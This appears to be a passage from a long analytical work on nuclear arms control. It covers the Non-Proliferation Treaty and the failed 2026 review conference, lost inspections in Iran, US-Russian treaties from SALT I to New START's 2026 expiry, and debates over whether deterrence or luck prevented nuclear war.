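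As the Cold War ended, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so South Africa's leaders had less to fear. They also hoped to end their country's isolation, and some may have wanted to avoid leaving bombs to a government led by Nelson Mandela's party. North Korea, by contrast, lost its Soviet protector and felt more exposed. The treaty gave South Africa a credible way to prove that it had disarmed, but it did not make either government want to disarm.

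### Why so few?

Five countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1967, or six if Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, had one by then. Only four others have done so since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The treaty may have caused this slowdown, but the countries with the strongest motives probably built their bombs first, so the spread might have slowed anyway. Countries that still wanted a bomb could also stay outside the treaty, as India, Pakistan and South Africa did, so membership is partly a sign that a country had already decided against the bomb.

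Technical difficulty explains some of the failures. Libya spent decades on a programme that never came close to producing a weapon. After India's 1974 explosion, the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common restrictions, which made secret programmes slower and more expensive. But Japan, West Germany, Canada and Sweden could have built bombs by the 1970s or soon after, and North Korea later built them despite being poor and isolated.

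Most of the treaty's members never seriously tried to build nuclear weapons. They had no enemy against whom a bomb would help, and they had better uses for the money. Interest can also fade, as it did in Sweden after two decades of studying nuclear weapons. Lack of interest explains why most countries have no bomb, but not why countries that felt threatened and could have built one did not.

For them, American protection and pressure mattered most. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on an American promise to defend them, which made a bomb less necessary and let Washington threaten to withdraw it. When the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea in 1971, Seoul began a secret weapons programme. American officials threatened to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea abandoned its plan to buy a French plutonium plant. The United States also shut down weapons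 work in Taiwan twice. But Britain and France wanted their own bombs despite having American protection. Washington also sometimes put other aims ahead of stopping the spread of weapons. It cut aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, then restored it two years later because it needed help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

The treaty probably did most to make these decisions last. A government that gives up the bomb worries that its neighbours will not, and inspections reduce that worry. The treaty also left no legal way to become a new nuclear power. This mattered when Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 Soviet long-range warheads in 1991. It sent them to Russia by 1996, in return for money, fuel and assurances about its borders that Russia later broke. Ukraine agreed largely because of American and Russian pressure, but both governments could point to a rule that nearly every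 country had accepted. Without the treaty there would probably be more than nine nuclear powers, though perhaps not the 25 Kennedy warned of.

### The failed conference of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. They last agreed on a substantive document in 2010 (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

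The 2026 NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May without agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the deadlock mainly to a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." American delegates insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

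The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else but worked together to weaken the text on disarmament. The United Nations reports that by the fourth revision, the draft no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty, or human control over nuclear weapons. The draft also no longer included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

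The loss of inspections in Iran threatens the treaty more directly than a third failure to agree on a closing document, which the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called "disastrous". No country left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and members' obligations do not depend on such a document.

### Iran after the bombing

In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors estimate that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. That is enough for about ten bombs:

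440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities

Bomb makers usually want uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Reaching 60% means removing around 988 of the other atoms, and going on to 90% means removing only about four more.

Inspectors had directly verified 432.9 kilograms of this stock. The other 8 kilograms were estimated from operating records and contained less than a fifth of a significant quantity. So although Iran had enriched uranium far beyond ordinary civilian needs, inspectors knew where nearly all of the material was.

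The inspectors had much less assurance about secret activities. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and not explained uranium traces at several undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th. Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

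The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some of the 13 undamaged facilities, but to none of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to visit, but Iran did not agree. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped completely until a visit to the Bushehr power station in June.

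*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the latest quarter. Nobody outside Iran had verified its highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA aims to detect the loss of such material within one month. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

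Iran blames the attackers. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that safe access to bombed sites was "materially impossible", and that international law lets a country suspend a duty that unforeseen events have made impossible. Najafi added that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of "even one gram". In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) replied for four Western governments that no technical or safety reason now prevented inspections and that Iran could not suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

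Najafi is right that the IAEA has not found diversion. The agency has said that it cannot verify there was none, which is a weaker finding but still a serious one. The danger of further bombing is real, but it does not explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of undamaged sites other than Bushehr. It also does not explain by itself why Iran will not say in writing where the uranium is. A more plausible reason is that the United States and Israel might use the answer to choose what to bomb next. Soviet leaders objected to inspection for the same reason in 1946.

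The attacks therefore reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left the outside world knowing far less about what Iran still has. Iraq is an uncomfortable precedent, because its secret programme grew after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Whether the attacks were worth the loss of knowledge depends largely on whether Iran can still reach its uranium stock and has a working plant to enrich it further. Inspectors cannot now establish this.

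On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, voted against the referral. Iranian officials say they would accept inspections again as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

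Iran's parliament has been debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Supporters of leaving can point out that Iran was bombed while still a member, whereas North Korea left, built a bomb and hasn't been bombed. But North Korea already had artillery within range of Seoul, which helped deter an American attack in 1994, long before its first nuclear test. Iran would also have to give three months' notice, during which its enemies could attack again.

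## Verified limits on American and Russian arsenals, 1972–2026

On 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would negotiate limits on their own long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments did not trust each other to report honestly, so in 1972 they limited only what their satellites could count. By 1988 each country had inspectors living outside a missile factory in the other, and from 2011 inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. The last of these agreements expired in February 2026, and negotiations to replace it have not begun.

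### Why leave cities undefended?

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas against missiles, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one.

Leaving cities undefended on purpose can make sense because a modest defence is most useful to the side that attacks first. A hundred interceptors cannot stop 200 missiles even if every interceptor hits. But if the defended country strikes first and leaves its enemy with 18 missiles, as in the earlier example of 200 silos, the same interceptors might stop nearly all of them. Each side's defences would therefore make the other fear a first strike, and the cheapest response would be to build more missiles. When Robert McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily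 that defence was moral and attack was not. Soviet leaders had changed their minds by 1972, probably in part because they expected the Americans to build a better defence.

The other agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. Analysts could use photographs from Corona's successor satellites to count silos, which take many months to dig, and submarines, which shipyards build in the open. The agreement left out spare missiles in warehouses and warheads inside nose cones because satellite photographs could not show them.

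Each side verified both agreements through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The Soviet Union did not have to declare what it owned, because the negotiators worked from American figures for both countries. General Nikolai Ogarkov once took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

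### Ten warheads in one silo

SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. By 1978 it had put three warheads on each of 550 ICBMs and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. The other 504 ICBMs and 160 submarine missiles still had one target each:

504 + 160 + (550 × 3) + (496 × 10) ≈ 7,300

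The United States had 1,710 launchers throughout, but they could now hit more than four times as many targets. The Soviet Union followed with 308 heavy ICBMs that could carry ten warheads each. That was enough to aim two warheads at every American silo with nearly a thousand left over, and such a surplus makes a first strike on silos tempting.

In 1970, negotiators discussed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Radar can observe missile tests, so a ban on testing would have been the easiest to check. But the Americans had already tested these missiles and the Soviets had not, so a test ban would have frozen the American lead. Moscow instead proposed a ban on production, which satellites could not verify. The Americans asked for inspections they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about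 the consequences of these weapons.

SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them. The Senate never approved the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both countries roughly kept to its limits until 1986.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach any city in Western Europe. NATO decided to deploy American missiles in response. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel that deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Many people thought the offer was propaganda, since it asked the Soviet Union to destroy missiles already in place while the United States only gave up planned ones. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed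 a treaty on very similar terms.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them:

| Country | Missiles | Number destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| Soviet Union | Older SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 |
| Soviet Union | Shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23 | 957 |
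| Soviet Union | Cruise missiles | 80 |
| United States | Pershing II | 234 |
| United States | Older Pershing IA | 169 |
| United States | Cruise missiles | 443 |

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, crews burned, crushed or blew up missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. In the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026), the former White House official Timothy Morrison calls it perhaps the most successful arms control treaty the United States ever signed, because the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many weapons as the United States. The Soviet Union did have to destroy more than twice as many missiles, but both countries could remove the warheads first and keep them.

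Verification was difficult at the Votkinsk plant, west of the Urals, because it had assembled SS-20s and continued to make the SS-25, a permitted ICBM with a very similar first stage. Satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister. The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant and watch its gate day and night for up to 13 years. They measured every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, X-rayed missiles in their canisters, and could have up to eight canisters a year opened. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant in Utah in the same way. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year to other listed sites, a number that later fell to 15 and then ten.

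For forty years Soviet leaders had treated inspectors as spies. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and he considered the SS-20 a mistake because it had led NATO to deploy American missiles that could hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes. In September 1986 his government accepted foreign inspections of military exercises. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that Reagan limit missile defence research before they could agree on missiles in Europe. The American deployment gave him something to bargain for, but it does not by itself explain the agreement, because Yuri Andropov's government had responded to the same missiles in 1983 by walking out of the talks.

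Inspection was also less dangerous for Gorbachev than for Stalin. An inspector's map in 1946 might have helped American bombers destroy the whole Soviet atomic programme. By 1987 the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads that could survive a first strike, so it could more safely show Americans a factory. After Soviet negotiators accepted visits to almost any site, the United States withdrew its own demand for them, partly because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet visitors.

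### Counting rules

START, signed in July 1991, limited long-range nuclear forces. Like SALT II, it counted missiles by type, so every missile of a type credited with ten warheads counted as ten, even if it carried fewer. Both sides also had to share the signals their missiles transmitted during test flights. These signals reveal how many warheads a missile can release.

| Agreement | In force | Limits on each side | Main checks |
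| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I | 1972–1977 | Missile launchers, frozen | Satellites |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No land-based missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 |
| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspectors, shared data and test signals |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 2,200 deployed warheads | None of its own |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, 800 launchers in all | Inspectors until 2020, shared data until 2023 |

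Under New START, the United States and Russia counted the warheads actually on each missile. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with a serial number for each. Between lists they notified each other when a missile moved or left service, and had sent more than 25,000 such messages by early 2023.

Inspectors could make 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. They arrived at short notice, and the hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile. Technicians removed its nose cone and covered the warheads to hide the design, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers. If a country had secretly overloaded 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would find at least one

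1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65%

of the time in a year, and 88% of the time over two years. Overloading 2% of the missiles would escape notice in most years, but would also add few warheads.

Bombers were the main weakness of the count, because each counted as one warhead however many it could carry. This is why the United States could be within New START's limit of 1,550 even though independent estimates put its deployed warheads at about 1,770. It has about 1,370 on missiles, and adding one for each of some 50 bombers gives 1,420, the number it declared in September 2022. Russia declared 1,549. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the treaty's limit 74% below START's, but the comparison is rough because the two treaties counted warheads very differently. The Heritage Foundation's *New START and the Future of U.S. National Security* criticises the treaty for setting no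 limit on warheads per ICBM and for having no permanent monitors, such as those the Americans kept at Votkinsk until START expired in 2009.

### Treaties or the end of the Cold War?

The dates suggest that these treaties were not the main cause of the fall in the world stockpile since the mid-1980s, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative credits them with helping. The American stockpile fell by half, from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in September 1994, before START took effect that December. No treaty between Washington and Moscow has ever required either to dismantle a warhead. Many of the discarded weapons were short-range ones that no treaty covered. President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 that he would withdraw most of them, and Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals in response. With the Warsaw Pact gone, neither army needed nuclear shells for a battle in Germany.

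The INF Treaty is more likely than START or New START to have caused reductions, since it removed modern missiles while the Cold War was still going on. START and New START mostly made cuts in long-range forces orderly and visible, and so harder to reverse in secret. In DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the senior American arms control official says that Russia ignored its promises of the early 1990s on short-range weapons and still has thousands of them. Unlike the treaties, those promises came with no inspections, so outsiders cannot establish exactly what Russia did with the weapons.

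### How the limits came apart

President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have banned ICBMs with multiple warheads. The United States has since deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at a single site, though the withdrawal left it free to build more. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as answers to American missile defence. DiNanno now cites both weapons among the reasons why New START was inadequate.

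In 2019 President Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty after it concluded that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a right to inspect the other's missiles under it.

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and it seems to have largely done so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large violation, though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

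New START could not be extended again. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like "a good idea", but his government never formally replied, as Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, but Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* reports that the United States denied any "gentlemen's agreement" existed. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

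The two arsenals are now without agreed limits. Many accounts call this the first such period since 1972, but they leave out the years when SALT I had lapsed and SALT II was unratified, as Lewis and Stein (2026) acknowledge in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The ABM Treaty was in force throughout those years, however, and there is nothing comparable today.

### Two rivals instead of one

American officials' main argument against the old limits is that they did not cover China. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio writes that China has gone from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and will have over 1,000 by 2030. His 2020 figure may be too low, since *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford's arms control centre CISAC, gives 250 for 2015, and China is unlikely to have had fewer five years later. Either way, the arsenal is growing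 fast. In 2021 researchers found three fields with a total of about 320 new ICBM silos.

Aiming two warheads at each of those silos would take 640 more American warheads, which is over 40% of what New START allowed. The United States does not need them to be sure of retaliating, because it already has about 970 warheads on submarines that neither rival can easily find. The case for a larger force therefore depends heavily on whether the United States should be able to destroy China's missiles as well as its cities. Trying to gain that ability would repeat the security dilemma with three countries, because it would give China a reason to build still more, and Beijing would also see a larger Chinese force as protection against a first strike.

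DiNanno also complained that New START covered nearly all deployed American weapons but left out Russia's short-range ones, and that Russia had stopped letting anyone check the rest. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), opponents also feared that a one-year extension would lead to more, because each renewal would create an expectation of another.

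Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, wanted to accept Putin's offer of a one-year extension. She told senators in *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment* (Gottemoeller, 2026) that the United States could use the year to prepare for China without facing a rapid expansion of Russia's arsenal at the same time. Satellites had been able to confirm roughly what Russia deployed. With a full treaty, the United States could also require Russia to explain anything suspicious. The two other witnesses advised against an extension, according to Defense Daily's *One-Year New START Extension May Not Be In The Cards*.

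Both countries removed warheads from their missiles to comply with New START and could put many back. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each could add:

| | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICBMs | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500, or 800–900 at the very most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but loading its submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. These numbers do not support the fear that Russia would quickly pull ahead using warheads it already has. Gottemoeller's warning is based more on Russia's working production lines, which would matter more over several years.

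For that reason, the one-year offer was probably worth taking. The United States would have given up little, since most of the extra warheads would have taken about a year to deploy anyway, and either side could have quit. The objections to another long treaty like the 2010 one are much stronger. It would leave out Russia's short-range weapons and China, and it would need inspectors whom Russia will not currently admit.

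The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not negotiate on disarmament "at this stage" and that the United States and Russia should cut first. China has about 620 warheads and the other two have 5,000 or more each, so it would have little reason to accept a common ceiling unless it was close to its own level. The United States might have to offer something else, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests giving up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. In May 2026, China and Russia condemned the shield as a threat to strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

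### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint declaration. Each government put its own country first in the title, as in the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of the declaration's four points, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

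The declaration gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention arms reductions. Putin conceded that it set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The sentence about nuclear war comes from Reagan and Gorbachev's first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. They also endorsed the principle of halving their arsenals and the idea of a separate agreement on missiles in Europe, and their arms negotiators were already meeting. No such talks were under way in 2026. In September the Kremlin's spokesman had said that they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

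In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". The same three countries, with Britain and France, issued the sentence in 2022 alongside the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen text omits that goal. The five have also held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. Still, a promise to discuss risks may be the most China will accept for now. Gottemoeller had told senators that Beijing seemed more open to discussing risks than to accepting limits.

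Kimball wants all five to freeze their long-range missiles and bombers and add no warheads to them while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar scheme in which countries would help one another count launchers from space, without inspectors. But as in 1972, satellites could not see how many warheads were on each missile, and the United States and Russia both now have hundreds more in storage that they could load.

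## Whether deterrence or luck prevented nuclear war

People who cite the Cold War as a precedent usually assume they know why it did not end in a nuclear war. If deterrence prevented one, others might copy the strategy of arming against a rival and threatening to retaliate, but if the two sides were mostly lucky, the same policies could fail next time. Scholars have proposed several explanations and tried to calculate the risk. The evidence counts against a very high yearly risk, but it cannot show whether the Cold War was fairly safe or dangerous.

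### Was a third world war ever likely?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave nuclear weapons much of the credit. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) argued that governments often start wars because they misjudge them, as Britain and France did when they went to war with Russia in 1854 expecting an easy victory. Nuclear weapons make that mistake much harder to make, because a leader doesn't need to compare armies to see that the country might lose everything. Waltz also argued that new technology upsets the military balance less than it used to. The battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a better missile doesn't make the other side's missiles useless, because missiles don't fight each other.

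Waltz also credited the presence of only two great powers, which meant that each knew who its enemy was and neither depended heavily on allies. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who coined the term "Long Peace" for the years after 1945, likewise thought nuclear weapons had removed the optimism that leads to war, according to E-International Relations.

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), John Mueller argued that a third world war would have been unlikely even without the bomb. He listed four other restraints: both superpowers remembered the Second World War, both were fairly content with what they had won in it, Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open conquest, and leaders on both sides believed that a small war could grow into a ruinous one.

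Stalin also knew what American industry could do, because the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots during the Second World War. If the Soviet Union had overrun Western Europe, Mueller argued, it would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the United States from mobilising.

An obvious objection to Mueller's argument is that the horror of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that Germany and Japan had wanted more territory, whereas the only countries strong enough to start a world war after 1945 were the two main victors, both satisfied with what they had. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* points out that nobody can prove or disprove this. It adds that the effects of nuclear weapons were so certain that no general could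 hope to win with a clever surprise.

Earlier history gives some idea of how unusual the Long Peace is. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, uses a list of nine wars between 1495 and 1945 that each involved at least two-thirds of the great powers. Such a war began in about 2.6% of the years that started without one, but the rate varied from 0.8% to 6% between one 150-year stretch and another. If nuclear weapons had made no difference, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without such a war would be

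at 0.8% a year: 0.992<sup>81</sup> = 52%

at 2.6% a year: 0.974<sup>81</sup> = 12%

at 6% a year: 0.94<sup>81</sup> = 0.7%

The peace is somewhat surprising if general wars occur at their long-run rate, which gives Waltz modest support, but it needs no special explanation at the lowest rate. Lundgren calculated that nuclear threats had prevented about 65% of the general wars that would otherwise have occurred, but the 95% range ran from 0.5% to 99.9%, so the estimate is consistent with almost any view of deterrence.

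### The taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders had come to regard using the bomb as wrong in itself, not just unwise. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

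American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. Conventional bombs could destroy most targets just as well, and leaders worried that China or the Soviet Union would join the fighting. Because these reasons and the moral one all favored restraint, historians cannot easily measure how much the taboo contributed.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans share the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Their 2015 survey described an imaginary war in which Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and a ground invasion had stalled. Respondents could continue the invasion, in which 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb, and about 48% still did when the number of civilian deaths was raised to 2 million. In an earlier experiment with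 Daryl Press, fewer than one in five Americans preferred a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory when conventional weapons would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

People answering a survey do not face allies, retaliation or blame, so these results are weak evidence of what a president would do, but they suggest that voters would not reliably hold a president back. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops that James Acton and other researchers held in 2024 with nuclear specialists and skilled forecasters. Participants generally thought that if an enemy used a nuclear weapon first, concern for the taboo would not influence the American response much.

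The nuclear taboo probably helps explain restraint in limited wars like Vietnam, but it explains much less about the superpower confrontation, where American officers had planned attacks that would kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Did the larger arsenal win?

If deterrence did keep the peace, it may have required only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, or it may have worked better for the side with more weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The state with the larger arsenal got its way about half the time, and the state with the smaller one less than a fifth of the time. Kroenig attributes this to brinkmanship, in which a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one.

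Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. They looked at about 200 threats since 1918 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states got their way about 20% of the time, and other states about 32%. They argued that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for forcing concessions, because few governments believe that a rival would start a nuclear war over a demand.

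Neither data set is very strong. Kroenig's 20 crises yield 52 observations only because each pair of opponents is counted twice, once from each side, and some crises include several pairs. He also counts the Cuban crisis as an American victory, although the United States secretly traded away its missiles in Turkey. Most of the threats in the other study had little to do with nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers may fail more often because they make bigger demands.

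The two studies also address different questions, so both could be partly right. Superiority might help in the rare crisis between two nuclear powers but be useless for coercing other states. Even on Kroenig's account, though, a state with more weapons wins by accepting more danger, so his findings poorly support the claim that superiority makes nuclear war less likely.

### Seventy-seven years without a war

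Benoît Pelopidas thinks explanations of this kind give leaders too much credit. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he warned that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself a danger. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he complained that scholars had left luck out of their accounts, although political and military leaders had long acknowledged it. In this sense, a crisis ends luckily when the outcome depends on something that nobody in charge controls.

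How much luck the world would have needed to avoid nuclear war depends on the yearly risk. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years before 2026. If the risk of nuclear war is *r* every year, the chance of no war in that time is (1 − *r*)<sup>77</sup>. The third column of the table shows how likely each of the three levels of risk should now seem to someone who first thought them equally likely.

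| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without war | Confidence in this level after 77 years | Chance of war in the next 77 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 66% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 33% | 54% |
| 5% | 2% | 1% | 98% |

The record counts heavily against an annual risk of 5%, because 77 years without nuclear war are 48 times more likely if the risk is 0.1%. But they are only twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so a person who already leaned towards either figure has little reason to change their mind. The period without nuclear war would have to last about 330 years, until roughly 2280, for the evidence to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to one. The confidence levels in the table imply a 24% chance of nuclear war in the next 77 years.

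The risk was not constant. Hellman suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. If Kennedy was right to put the chance of war in that crisis at one in three or higher, the crisis alone was as dangerous as 40 or more years at an annual risk of 1%. The calculation still limits the average annual risk, but an average of 1% could mean decades of very low risk and two weeks of very high risk.

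### Would anyone be left to notice?

The calculation also works only if a nuclear war would leave survivors to look back on it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who asked about the risk would find that no such war had happened, even if the risk had been 5% a year. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. On this reasoning, a record of survival provides no evidence about the risk of extinction.

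A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, however. Even the worst war in the 2022 famine study, which killed more than 5 billion people, left roughly three in ten alive after two years. Suppose that wars are always that bad and that one counts people across all the ways history might have gone. If *S* is the chance of no war, the share of people who find a peaceful record is

*S* ÷ (*S* + 0.3 × (1 − *S*))

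That comes to 98% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 6% at 5%. The evidence favoring a 0.1% yearly risk over 5% weakens from 48:1 to about 16:1, which is still strong. The evidence favoring 0.1% over 1% almost disappears. For a smaller war that killed tens of millions, the correction would be negligible.

Philosophers disagree about whether to count people in this way. One rival rule also favours theories in which more people exist, and this second adjustment cancels the first, which restores the original figures. Either way, the effect is a reason to be slightly less reassured by the record, but not to ignore it.

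### Estimates from near misses

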